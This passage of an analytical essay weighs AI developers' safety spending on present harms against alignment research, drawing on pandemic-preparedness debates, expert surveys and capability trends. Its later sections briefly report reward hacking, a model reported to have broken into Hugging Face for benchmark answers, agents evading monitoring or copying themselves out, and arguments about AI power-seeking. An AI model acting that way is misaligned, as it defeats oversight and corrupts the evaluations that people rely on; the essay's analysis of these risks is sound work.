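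Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for preferring a tiny chance of a large enough benefit to a modest benefit that is certain. In *Summary*, a short guide to the debate, Harris describes someone with £1,500 to donate. One charity distributes mosquito nets and would probably save a life with the money. Another aims to simulate brains on computers so that valuable life can continue indefinitely, but this is probably physically impossible. Giving to the second charity seems absurd to many people, even if its expected value is higher.

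Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, argues that refusing to be fanatical leads to worse problems, such as having to turn down trades that look clearly good. Suppose you can save one life for certain. You would probably swap this for a 99 per cent chance of saving a thousand. You might then accept another swap that multiplies the lives by a thousand again and the probability by 0.99. After 2,000 such swaps, you would have about a 2 in a billion chance of saving an unimaginable number of people. To avoid this, you have to refuse one of the swaps, even though none looks worse than the one before.

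Wilkinson also argues that people who avoid fanaticism must let their choices depend on remote events they can't affect, including those in ancient Egypt. This can happen if each good life counts for less the more good lives there have already been. Before choosing a charity, a donor would then need to know how well the ancient Egyptians lived.

Some philosophers prefer to ignore very small probabilities. This gives them a reason to refuse the offer in Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to repay you by magic with an astronomical reward. *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* (Kosonen, 2023) examines what ignoring tiny probabilities would mean for people who prioritize the distant future. In *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, an interview about this work, Kosonen said that such people could do so and still prioritize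 the distant future.

Tarsney (2023) modelled how hard it is to make a predictable difference to the distant future and reached more mixed conclusions. The case for prioritizing the distant future looked robust for people who simply maximize expected value and don't mind relying on minuscule probabilities, but less secure for everyone else.

A developer that ignores small probabilities can go wrong by applying that rule to each user or project separately. The first self-harm step prevents 40 deaths among 50 million users, so it lowers the average user's risk by 0.8 in a million. If the developer ignored any reduction in a user's risk below 1 in a million, it would not take this step, and those 40 people would die. Similarly, 100 alignment projects that each lowered the probability of catastrophe by 0.5 in a million would together lower it by 1 in 20,000, but a developer that applied the same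 threshold to each project would fund none of them.

The safeguard still differs from the alignment project in that it will almost certainly save some lives, while the project will almost certainly save none. Expected value ignores this difference, and a developer that wants to be confident of doing some good could reasonably limit its spending on projects that are unlikely to succeed. But this objection is much stronger against projects whose estimated value depends on trillions of future lives than against one that needs to lower the risk to people alive today by a few in a million.

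### Do future generations count?

Human extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent all later generations from existing. Longtermists, who are especially concerned with the distant future, often argue that losing those generations would be overwhelmingly bad. Many people disagree, because someone who never exists doesn't miss anything.

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes whichever side is right. They consider a $400 billion package of US measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters, and assume it would lower the probability of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points over ten years. This would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7 per cent for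 ten years reduces it to $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80 per cent of the benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans already alive.

This is a good argument for the package but a weaker one for AI safety in particular. Most of the money would go to pandemic measures, and AI safety and governance would get at most $10 billion. The 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk covers all three dangers, and Shulman and Thornley don't give a separate figure for AI. On their assumptions, $10 billion of AI work would break even if it lowered the probability of catastrophe by about 1.5 in 100,000. That seems achievable, but nobody has measured how much such work would lower the probability.

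The result also depends on using the value of a statistical life. Shulman and Thornley show that at $100,000 per quality-adjusted life year, the benefit would be about $412 billion, just above the cost. At $50,000, a threshold American health researchers often cite, the benefit would be about half that and the package as a whole would cost more than its benefit, though they believe many of the individual measures would still pass. A developer that compares alignment research with self-harm safeguards should value a year of life equally in both, because otherwise the choice of method could decide the result.

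Shulman and Thornley also warn that a government that fully accepted the longtermist argument might have to cut pensions and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in the risk of extinction, which voters would reject. Similarly, a developer that counted the benefits to trillions of future people would fund every alignment project with the slightest chance of preventing extinction before it paid for any protection against fraud or self-harm. Shulman and Thornley expect the most useful measures to pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, so the extra spending that only the longtermist argument justifies would achieve much less per dollar.

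The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the arithmetic behind the largest longtermist claims, because preventing one catastrophe doesn't protect humanity from all the others. Suppose the probability of extinction is r in every century, and each century that humanity survives has a value of v. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r) ÷ r.

If somebody removes all of this century's risk but later centuries stay as dangerous as before, the expected value of the future rises to v ÷ r. The gain is exactly v, the value of one century, whatever the risk per century (r). That is still a huge benefit, but it is far less than the value of the millions of centuries that some longtermists have in mind.

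This calculation depends on the risk staying constant. If the next century is unusually dangerous and later ones are much safer, surviving it could lead to a very long future. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, adds that the assumed constant risk may also be too high. An annual extinction risk of 0.1 per cent, a figure associated with the economist Nicholas Stern, gives humanity an expected future of 1,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks Stern's figure is at least ten times too high, and a risk of 0.01 per cent would give 10,000 years. If the two estimates are equally likely to be right, the expected future is 5,500 years, the same as under a constant annual risk of about 0.018 per cent, which is much closer to Ng's figure than to Stern's.

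In Jones's model, future people can affect the result without dominating it. Adding one future generation as large as the present one, with lives worth twice the remaining life of an average American today, raises the best level of spending from 15.8 to 29.5 per cent of GDP. Future generations would matter much less in the running example, because 10 million people die but humanity continues.

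## What does the dispute over pandemic preparedness funding teach?

Much like an AI developer, health ministries and aid donors can prepare for a severe pandemic that may be decades away, or spend the same money on malaria, tuberculosis and basic care, which saves lives this year. The choice became a public dispute after COVID-19, with detailed estimates on both sides, and enough has happened since to test some of the claims.

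### The case for spending more

In 2021 the G20 group of major economies asked a High Level Independent Panel, made up mainly of economic and financial experts, how to pay for pandemic preparedness. *A Global Deal for Our Pandemic Age* (2021), the panel's report, called for at least $15 billion a year of new international money, on top of higher health spending by poorer countries. The money would pay for disease surveillance, stronger national health systems, and factories that could quickly make vaccines and other supplies. The panel pointed out that a pandemic like COVID-19 costs government budgets 700 times that annual sum.

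The following year, the World Health Organization and World Bank's *Analysis of Pandemic Preparedness and Response (PPR) architecture, financing needs, gaps* (2022) put the total need at $31.1 billion a year. After allowing for what countries and donors could already be expected to pay, it found an international gap of at least $10.5 billion a year. The World Bank's new Pandemic Fund opened with pledges of $1.4 billion, as Devex reported, and had $1.7 billion by July 2023, according to slides posted by PAHO (2023), the health agency for the Americas. Even if donors had paid the full $1.7 billion in a single year, it would have covered only about a sixth of that year's gap.

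The panel's 700-fold comparison is less persuasive than it looks because the $15 billion is a certain cost every year, while a pandemic may not happen in a given year. A fair comparison has to account for how often pandemics happen.

### How often do severe epidemics happen?

*Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) compiles records of 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945. It measures each epidemic's intensity as deaths per year per thousand people in the world. The number of epidemics varied a lot over time, but the mix of small and large ones followed the same pattern. The paper therefore uses the long record to estimate how much rarer large epidemics are than small ones, and the years from 2000 to 2019 to estimate how often epidemics start now.

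Marani and colleagues found that an epidemic as intense as COVID-19 should happen about every 129 years, which means a 54 per cent chance of at least one in a century, and one as intense as the 1918 influenza about every 880 years. They originally gave 59 and 400 years, but revised code fixed an error, according to the page for their data, *A Global Epidemics Dataset (1500-2020)* (2021). The error had made severe epidemics look more than twice as frequent as the data implied.

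### Calculating an expected annual loss

An expected annual loss is the damage from each size of disaster multiplied by its probability in a given year, added up across all sizes.

| Pandemic (all figures invented) | Chance per year | Loss if it happens | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 2% | $1 trillion | $20 billion |
| Severe | 0.5% | $10 trillion | $50 billion |
| Extreme | 0.05% | $100 trillion | $50 billion |
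| Total | | | $120 billion |

The extreme pandemic happens only once in 2,000 years on average, but it contributes as much to the total as the severe one. An analyst who left it out because nobody had ever seen one would lower the estimate by more than 40 per cent.

Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023) did this calculation in *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, using Marani and colleagues' corrected model. They valued each death at $1.3 million, an estimate of the average value of a statistical life worldwide. They estimated lost economic output from a curve fitted to only five outbreaks, and assumed that losses from closed schools rise in proportion. They calculated an expected loss of $712 billion a year, 73 per cent of it from deaths.

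The $712 billion is a constant annual sum equivalent to a stream of losses that grows with the world economy. The expected loss in the starting year is lower, at about $427 billion. Converting the losses at a discount rate of 2 per cent instead of 4 raises the annual sum to $2.1 trillion. At 4 per cent, halving the probability of pandemics reduces it to $356 billion.

The result also depends on the largest pandemic the calculation includes. In Marani and colleagues' data, doubling the intensity of a large epidemic makes it only about 40 per cent less likely. Because deaths double while the likelihood falls by less than half, the expected number of deaths keeps growing as the analyst includes larger pandemics, so the analyst has to set a limit. Glennerster and colleagues set it at a high estimate of the intensity of the 1918 influenza. Without that limit, the expected loss would roughly double,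 to about $1.5 trillion a year.

They then examined a plan to spend $60 billion on vaccine factories and supplies, and $5 billion a year afterwards, so that the world could vaccinate 70 per cent of its population within six months. Governments that waited for a pandemic to start before building would reach the same coverage about seven months later. Preparing early would bring $539 billion more in expected benefits. It would cost $35 billion more, after subtracting income from renting out the factories, for a net gain of $504 billion.

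This conclusion holds even if the estimates are far off. Early investment would still beat waiting unless pandemics were about 20 times rarer than Glennerster and colleagues assumed, and the coding error had changed the estimated frequency only about twofold. In the running example, though, a tenfold error would overturn the case for alignment research.

### The case against

The best-developed criticism comes from REPPARE, a research project at the University of Leeds. In *The Cost of Pandemic Preparedness*, Brown, Bell and colleagues (2024) accept that some preparation is worthwhile but argue that the funding requests rest on weak evidence and ignore what else the money could buy. The Brownstone Institute, an American organization known for opposing COVID-19 lockdowns, supported their research, which is a reason to check their claims carefully. Most can be checked against published documents.

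Three major estimates of the annual cost of pandemic preparedness fall between $31.1 billion and $35.7 billion, but they are not independent. The G20 panel relied on costings by the consultancy McKinsey and on an earlier report by the World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Bank. The WHO and World Bank then used McKinsey's and the panel's figures for their own 2022 estimate, as they openly state. The three estimates therefore provide little more evidence than one would. AI forecasts can have the same problem. For example, citing both Gan's model and the AI Futures Project scenario behind it would count one judgement twice.

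Brown and colleagues also object that estimates of the cost of COVID-19 include the effects of lockdowns and travel bans, which were policy choices. This is a fair criticism of the G20 panel's 700-fold comparison, but it barely weakens Glennerster and colleagues' result, because deaths alone account for $519 billion of their $712 billion. They also found that investing early would be better than waiting even if deaths were given no value.

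A companion REPPARE report, *Rational Policy Over Panic* (2024), disputes the claim that outbreaks are becoming more frequent, arguing that better tests explain much of the recorded increase. Marani and colleagues' estimates use the recent rate as it stands, so they don't depend on a rising trend. Marani and colleagues also report what would happen if the rate tripled, but anyone who doubts the trend can ignore that scenario.

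The most important objection is that spending on preparedness could take money from other health aid. The $10.5 billion gap equals more than a quarter of all international health aid in 2022, and about half of what donors gave in 2018. The G20 High Level Independent Panel anticipated this objection and insisted that the new money add to existing aid, but donors were free to ignore that condition. Brown and colleagues report that aid for basic health care fell by about a third between 2019 and 2020 while total health aid rose. But most of the extra aid in those years went to the COVID-19 response, which suggests that pandemics take money from basic care. That is partly an argument for preparing.

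### Would malaria spending save more lives?

Glennerster and colleagues' own figures lend support to the critics' objection about opportunity cost. Their expected loss implies an average of about 240,000 pandemic deaths a year at the start. Malaria kills more than 600,000 people a year and tuberculosis about 1.3 million, according to Brown and colleagues' report. Malaria mostly kills young children, whereas COVID-19 mostly killed old people, so the gap between malaria and pandemics would be wider in DALYs.

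Comparing what each dollar achieves is more useful. If all $539 billion of the vaccine plan's expected benefits came from lives saved, at $1.3 million each, the plan would save about 415,000 lives for $35 billion, or roughly $84,000 per life. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, has estimated that giving out bed nets against malaria saves a life for around $5,000. The vaccine plan can therefore be worth 15 times its cost and still save far fewer lives per dollar than bed nets.

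But malaria programmes could not use unlimited money at that price. Brown and colleagues put malaria funding in 2021 at $3.5 billion, against a target of $7.3 billion. A planner who controlled all the money would probably fill much of that $3.8 billion gap before paying for vaccine factories. It is much easier to show that preparation is better than doing nothing than to show that it is better than the best alternative, and the same is true of alignment research.

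### What happened to the budgets in 2025 and 2026?

After both sides had argued about how to divide health aid, the total shrank. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation estimated that health aid fell from $49.6 billion in 2024 to $39.1 billion in 2025, mainly because the United States cut its contributions. The Global Fund, which pays for work on AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, asked for $18 billion in its 2025 fundraising round and had received pledges of $11.3 billion by the end of its November summit.

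Preparedness also lost funding. In August 2025 the US health department cancelled 22 projects to develop mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million. WHO cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth, and the United States left the organization in January 2026.

Cuts to preparedness therefore did not pay for more malaria treatment. Teams inside an AI company could make the same mistake by fighting over their shares of a safety budget while executives cut the total.

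### The pandemic that never came

In early 1976 a new swine influenza virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and killed one of them. Some scientists feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. In March President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate every American. The programme began in October and reached more than 40 million people, but the virus never spread beyond the base. The government stopped the programme in December after some recipients developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder that can cause paralysis. Researchers later estimated the extra risk at about 1 in 100,000, or roughly 400 cases.

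The absence of a pandemic doesn't prove that preparing was wrong, though people often cite the programme as a blunder. If there had been a 2 per cent chance of a pandemic in which the vaccine would save 100,000 lives (both figures are invented), the programme would have saved 2,000 lives in expectation, at a cost of $67,500 each.

The better criticism concerns how the government decided. In *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), a review for the health department, Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg criticized officials for combining the decision to make the vaccine with the decision to give it to everyone, and for not planning when to reconsider. The government could have manufactured and stored the vaccine, then waited for signs that the virus was spreading. That would have delayed vaccination somewhat if a pandemic had come, but would have avoided most of the harm when it didn't.

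### Panic, neglect and voters

Preparedness budgets tend to rise after an outbreak and shrink once people stop worrying. Health officials call this the cycle of panic and neglect. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, the main US programme for preparing state and local health departments received about $940 million a year. By 2019 it received about $675 million, before adjusting for inflation. The cycle started again after COVID-19. Glennerster and colleagues report that manufacturers were already closing mRNA vaccine capacity in 2022, although producing enough vaccine for 70 per cent of the world would have taken more than a year and a half even at the peak rate.

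Elections may be part of the reason. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra (2009) compared disaster spending in US counties with the counties' votes in presidential elections. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparedness. This gives politicians who want votes a reason to favor relief over preparedness, even though Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage.

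The study covers storms and floods rather than epidemics, and voters may ignore preparedness because they can't see it. AI companies don't face elections, but customers, journalists and investors can also see a quick response to a scandal more easily than the prevention of an accident.

### Did better-prepared countries do better?

The 2019 Global Health Security Index scored countries on their preparedness and ranked the United States first and Britain second. Both then had high death rates from COVID-19. The G20 panel conceded in a footnote that such scores had not been very useful for predicting how individual countries would do.

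Early comparisons of COVID-19 deaths made well-prepared countries look worse than they were, because countries with better laboratories and records counted more of their deaths. Two later studies allowed for under-reporting but reached different conclusions. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, 2022) examined 177 countries and found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Countries where people trusted the government and one another had fewer infections. *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19 excess mortality* (Ledesma and colleagues, 2023) compared total deaths with the number expected in a normal year and adjusted for age. It found that countries with higher scores had fewer excess deaths, although the United States did much worse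 than its score predicted.

Some of Ledesma's co-authors came from organizations that developed the index. Neither study can show what caused the differences, but together they suggest that the scores may have measured real capacity but not whether governments would use it well. A developer's written emergency plan has the same limitation, so a surprise drill would be a better test than a checklist.

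### Spending that is useful in ordinary times

The G20 panel wanted "ever-warm" factories that would make products for existing diseases between pandemics. Glennerster and colleagues assume that renting out spare capacity would recover 70 per cent of its cost, cutting annual upkeep from $5 billion to $1.5 billion. Regular use also reveals faults. During COVID-19, Emergent BioSolutions, a company contracted to provide reserve capacity, failed to deliver vaccine because of contamination.

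An AI developer can apply this to systems that monitor AI agents. A monitor that catches fraud is tested every day, while one built only to detect an escape attempt might fail the first time it is needed. If a monitor also reduces present harms, the developer can justify its funding with a smaller assumed reduction in the risk of catastrophe. In the running example, a $20 million monitor that prevented 320 DALYs of present harm would match the second medical-advice step if it also lowered the probability of catastrophe by 0.8 in a million, half the reduction that alignment research needs.

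However, capacity in everyday use may be unavailable in an emergency. Very few factories that made childhood vaccines switched to COVID-19 vaccines, because children still needed those. Likewise, staff who review suicide risks could not simply abandon that work to investigate a rogue agent. A developer that counts them as emergency reserves needs to decide beforehand who would take over their cases.

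### Capacity that can expand quickly

Emergency funding was slow when COVID-19 began. A month after WHO declared an international emergency, two of the main emergency funds had allocated only $23.9 million between them, according to an article in Diplomatic Courier. Manufacturing capacity was a tighter limit than money. Glennerster and colleagues assume that, without advance investment, the world could build enough capacity during a pandemic to produce 4.5 billion vaccine courses a year. Vaccinating 70 per cent of people in six months would take well over twice that capacity.

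AI developers can move chips from one job to another much faster than a drug company can build a factory. People are harder to move, but a company could train some of its engineers to investigate dangerous model behaviour, give them access to the necessary tools, and agree in advance who may order them to stop other work. This would cost much less than employing them all as full-time investigators.

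The 1976 programme suggests keeping the decision to build such a reserve separate from the decision to use it. The developer could choose the warning signs that would trigger a response and set dates for reviewing them. But reserves help only if there is time to use them. A virus takes months to spread around the world, but an AI system that copied itself to outside computers might do so within hours, so protections against a danger that fast must already be running.

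### Stable funding

The G20 panel proposed that countries agree their contributions in advance, so that none would wait for the others to pay. Vaccine factories also need steady upkeep. Glennerster and colleagues assume that capacity loses 8 per cent of its value a year without maintenance, which would leave about 43 per cent after ten years.

Safety tools for AI probably lose value much faster, because the models they protect against or depend on change within months. If a monitoring system lost half its usefulness each year (an invented rate), only an eighth would remain after three years of neglect. Researchers who leave during a quiet period also take knowledge that a company can't quickly replace after an accident. Both are good reasons to commit money to long-term work for several years at a time.

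A guarantee can also protect work that has stopped being useful, as England's Cancer Drugs Fund showed. A developer could guarantee the fund's total for several years, let projects compete for the money, and fix a date for reviewing the total. This would prevent a single scandal from emptying the fund, while still allowing projects to end.

### Where the analogy fails

Pandemic planners have centuries of recorded deaths to study, but nobody has observed a permanent loss of human control over AI. Counting small AI incidents, such as agents that evade monitoring, would not be enough to extrapolate to large ones using Marani and colleagues' method. The method also requires a record of how often small events turn out to be large, and AI has no such record for catastrophes. It also assumes that the pattern stays the same over time, which is doubtful for AI because next year's systems may be able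 to do things that this year's could not. Even with 395 epidemics to study, one programming error changed the result more than twofold, so an estimate of the expected annual loss from AI catastrophe deserves much less confidence than one for pandemics.

An AI developer helps create the hazard it prepares for, so its closest parallel in health is a laboratory that studies dangerous viruses. The G20 panel called for a review of policies on experiments that can make viruses more dangerous, and for making those who fund them clearly responsible for safeguards. It cited a 2007 outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease, a livestock infection, that probably started with a leak from a British laboratory site. Brown and colleagues argue that if COVID-19 came from a laboratory, preparedness plans should put more emphasis on research safety. A laboratory's most effective precaution may be not to do a particular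 experiment, and an AI developer can also choose not to do a particular training run.

An AI developer's incentives also differ from a country's. Glennerster and colleagues calculate that the United States would gain $61 billion from investing in vaccine capacity even if no other country did, because its own citizens would benefit. They think guaranteed vaccines are unlikely to make countries seriously careless about controlling infections, because a pandemic would still do those countries so much harm. An AI developer would suffer only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe and would keep much of the profit from moving faster. It therefore has more reason than a country does to take greater risks once it has prepared for a catastrophe.

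## What evidence should inform the split?

A developer dividing its safety budget needs to know how large each harm is and how much of it the next dollar would prevent. Public debate is mostly about size, but size alone isn't enough to decide where to spend that dollar. The developer may have no available project that would reduce a very large harm, yet be able to prevent a modest one cheaply.

### How large are present harms?

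Incident databases cover the widest range of harms but are the hardest to interpret. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, reports 362 documented AI incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. Such counts depend heavily on news coverage, so they can rise when journalists take more interest in AI. The databases also record a fake picture of a politician and a chatbot's part in a death as one incident each, so nobody can convert the total into DALYs or dollars.

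Fraud is a present harm that can be measured in dollars. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) gave AI its own section for the first time in its report on 2025. IC3 received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. Those losses were about 4 per cent of the $20.877 billion total reported in SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026). They were slightly less than the $929 million that IC3 recorded for romance scams.

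Many victims never complain to the FBI. The Consumer Federation of America tried to correct for this and estimated total 2025 losses from online crime at $148.2 billion, about seven times the FBI's figure, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Its estimate for AI-enabled fraud, $6.3 billion, is also about seven times the FBI's, so it seems to have assumed that the FBI misses the same share of AI fraud as of other fraud. The FBI probably misses more AI fraud, because someone who sends money after a call from a cloned voice may never learn that the voice was fake. The FBI confirmed the use of AI in only $632 million of the $8.6 billion lost to investment scams and acknowledged that its AI figures could be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

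The same figures could also overstate the harm AI causes. Romance fraud is much older than chatbots, and some of the criminals who used AI would have stolen the money without it. A developer needs to know the extra loss due to AI, which neither the FBI nor the federation estimated.

Statistics on abuse imagery can jump for reasons unrelated to what people do with AI. The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children received about 67,000 reports connected with generative AI in 2024 and more than a million in 2025. Bloomberg found that the vast majority of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had discovered abuse material in data it collected for training models. Such reports don't show that anybody used AI to make an image. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity whose analysts assess the material themselves, provides better evidence. It found 3,440 AI-made videos of child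 sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. The number depends partly on where the analysts looked, but that could hardly explain such a large increase.

For self-harm, there isn't even a basic count of how many users ChatGPT has harmed or helped. OpenAI estimated that 1.2 million users a week showed signs of suicidal planning or intent, but that figure only measures how many people might need help.

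Developers' reports of misuse contain details that nobody else has. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organizations and demand ransoms, some above $500,000. In November it described a spying campaign that used Claude against about 30 targets and succeeded in a few cases. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. But a company can report only the misuse it detects. If it doubles its team of investigators and finds twice as many cases, misuse may not have increased.

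A few large cases can also distort annual totals. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup sent criminals about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of colleagues. That fraud, one of the costliest documented cases involving AI, equals almost 3 per cent of the AI-related losses that the FBI recorded for 2025.

Even an accurate total of fraud losses would be much larger than the amount one developer could prevent. Suppose AI fraud really costs $6.3 billion, one developer's models contribute to 10 per cent of it, and a new safeguard blocks half of those frauds. If four-fifths of the blocked criminals switch to another company's model and succeed, the safeguard saves victims $63 million, or 1 per cent of the total. If only two-fifths do, it saves three times as much. These shares are invented, and a developer can't learn from any fraud total what share of criminals would switch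 and succeed.

### How likely do experts think a catastrophe is?

There are no statistics on AI catastrophes, so estimates of their likelihood have to come from surveys. In the largest survey of AI researchers, Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 people in 2023. The median answer was a 5 per cent chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Other respondents gave the probability that this would happen because people couldn't control AI systems, and their median answer was 10 per cent. A catastrophe with one particular cause can't be more likely than the same catastrophe from any cause, so the answers depended partly on the wording. Only about 15 per cent of the people invited took part, and those most worried about AI may have been more willing to reply.

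In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together AI specialists and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting political and economic events. The median specialist gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. For a catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12 and 2.13 per cent. Months of debate did little to narrow the gap between the two groups' estimates.

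The two groups' estimates of extinction risk differ about eightfold. If a project removes a fixed share of the risk, its expected benefit differs by the same factor. This difference is almost enough to move alignment research from the top of the running example's list to the bottom.

In 2025 the institute checked the predictions that had come due and found little relationship between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of extinction risk, so the results do little to show which group to trust. Both groups had underestimated progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists had given 8.6 per cent, but AI systems reached it in July of that year.

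### Would advanced AI seek power?

Many of the higher estimates rely on the argument that AI systems would seek power because power is useful for almost any goal. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided this argument into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true: by 2070, people will be able to build powerful AI agents (65 per cent); they will have strong incentives to do so (80 per cent); they will find it much harder to build agents with the right goals than agents that only seem to have them (40 per cent); some of the faulty agents will seek power over people (65 per cent); these agents will gain power until humanity has lost control altogether (40 per cent); and the result will be a catastrophe (95 per cent). Multiplying these gives a probability of about 5 per cent that all six are true. Carlsmith later raised the estimate to more than 10 per cent.

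Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the leading arguments that AI systems will seek power prove too little. Power may be useful for most goals, but it doesn't follow that most agents will pursue it, still less that they will pursue it until they have permanently disempowered humanity. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law, and so wouldn't rob a bank to get it. An AI system with several goals could be similarly limited in how it pursues power.

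People who expect AI systems to develop dangerous goals often point to training that went wrong. In one experiment, an agent meant to water tomatoes earned a reward for seeing few dry plants, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Thorstad replies that such agents were very simple, whereas language models understand well what people mean. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, already an old model at the time, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused.

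Others have tried to prove mathematically that agents will seek power. Alexander Turner and colleagues studied agents that receive a reward for each state they reach, and showed that under most ways of assigning the rewards, agents do better by keeping their options open. Being shut down leaves only one option, so most such agents would avoid it. Thorstad replaces the "off" state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, such as different ways of counting sheep. The theorem then implies that most agents would choose to count sheep forever. If that seems unlikely for real systems, counting possible rewards is a poor way to predict what a trained system will do.

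The best reply is that a model can understand what people want without acting on it. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) reports that an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to a benchmark test. A model that capable could presumably have explained why this was wrong. Training that rewards success at long tasks may teach an agent to acquire resources and get around obstacles, even if the agent can answer moral questions well. Developers will also build many systems, so a catastrophe could happen even if most of them behaved well.

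This reply convincingly rebuts the idea that moral understanding is enough to make a system safe. It doesn't show that AI systems are likely to disempower humanity, since cheating on a test is very different from seeking permanent control. But Thorstad doesn't show that the probability is negligible, and a developer can have good reason to spend money on preventing a fairly unlikely danger.

Suppose a sceptic lowers Carlsmith's 40 per cent for the difficulty of building agents with the right goals to 10 per cent, and his 65 per cent for seeking power to 5 per cent (the lower values are invented, not Thorstad's). The overall probability falls from about 5 per cent to 0.1 per cent. With a $60 million budget, the alignment research in the running example has to lower the probability of catastrophe by 1.6 in a million to deserve funding. This is about 1/32,000 of Carlsmith's risk but 1/625 of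 the sceptic's, so to fund the research, the sceptic would have to expect it to remove a share of the risk about 50 times as large. Thorstad is therefore right that such doubts make addressing immediate harms relatively more attractive, but the effect on the budget depends on how much the research can achieve.

### What can current systems do?

Tests of dangerous abilities can narrow the disagreement about severe misuse. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. About half could use the internet but not AI. The others could also use the leading models of mid-2025, with safety classifiers switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed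 the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

With only nine successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results across all tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further through the procedures, leading at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Both groups nevertheless named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

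The trial is good evidence that models in 2025 could score very well on biology tests without turning beginners into competent virologists. A developer that relied on the test scores alone could have overestimated the danger from beginners and spent too much on it. But the trial didn't cover people with scientific training, and the models it used are now out of date. The UK government's AI Security Institute found in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. If that applied to laboratory advice, performance would have doubled about twice since the trial ended.

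The nonprofit evaluator METR measures general progress with time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes successfully 50% of the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons on METR's tasks, which are mostly software tasks, were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on harder tasks with checkable answers.

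The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the exact values. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long people take to complete tasks and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent. But a systematic error as large as the differences between the people tested would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Tenfold increases in the horizon also don't all represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

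Another weakness is that the tasks are tidier than real work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compared horizons estimated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 per cent success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found a similar gap when they asked models to design new AI evaluations and judged none of the designs useful.

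These criticisms are a good reason not to assume that a model with a 27-hour horizon can replace an employee for 27 hours, but they are less persuasive as evidence that progress is slow. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used the company's internal data and concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the plausible range was roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusion. The assessment is still better evidence than a company's survey of its own staff. In an earlier review, METR found that Anthropic's survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because the sample was small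 and people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

Faster progress leaves less time for alignment research, so a developer has more reason to fund it early. But faster progress isn't evidence that the research will work or that more capable systems will have dangerous goals.

### Are agents becoming harder to oversee?

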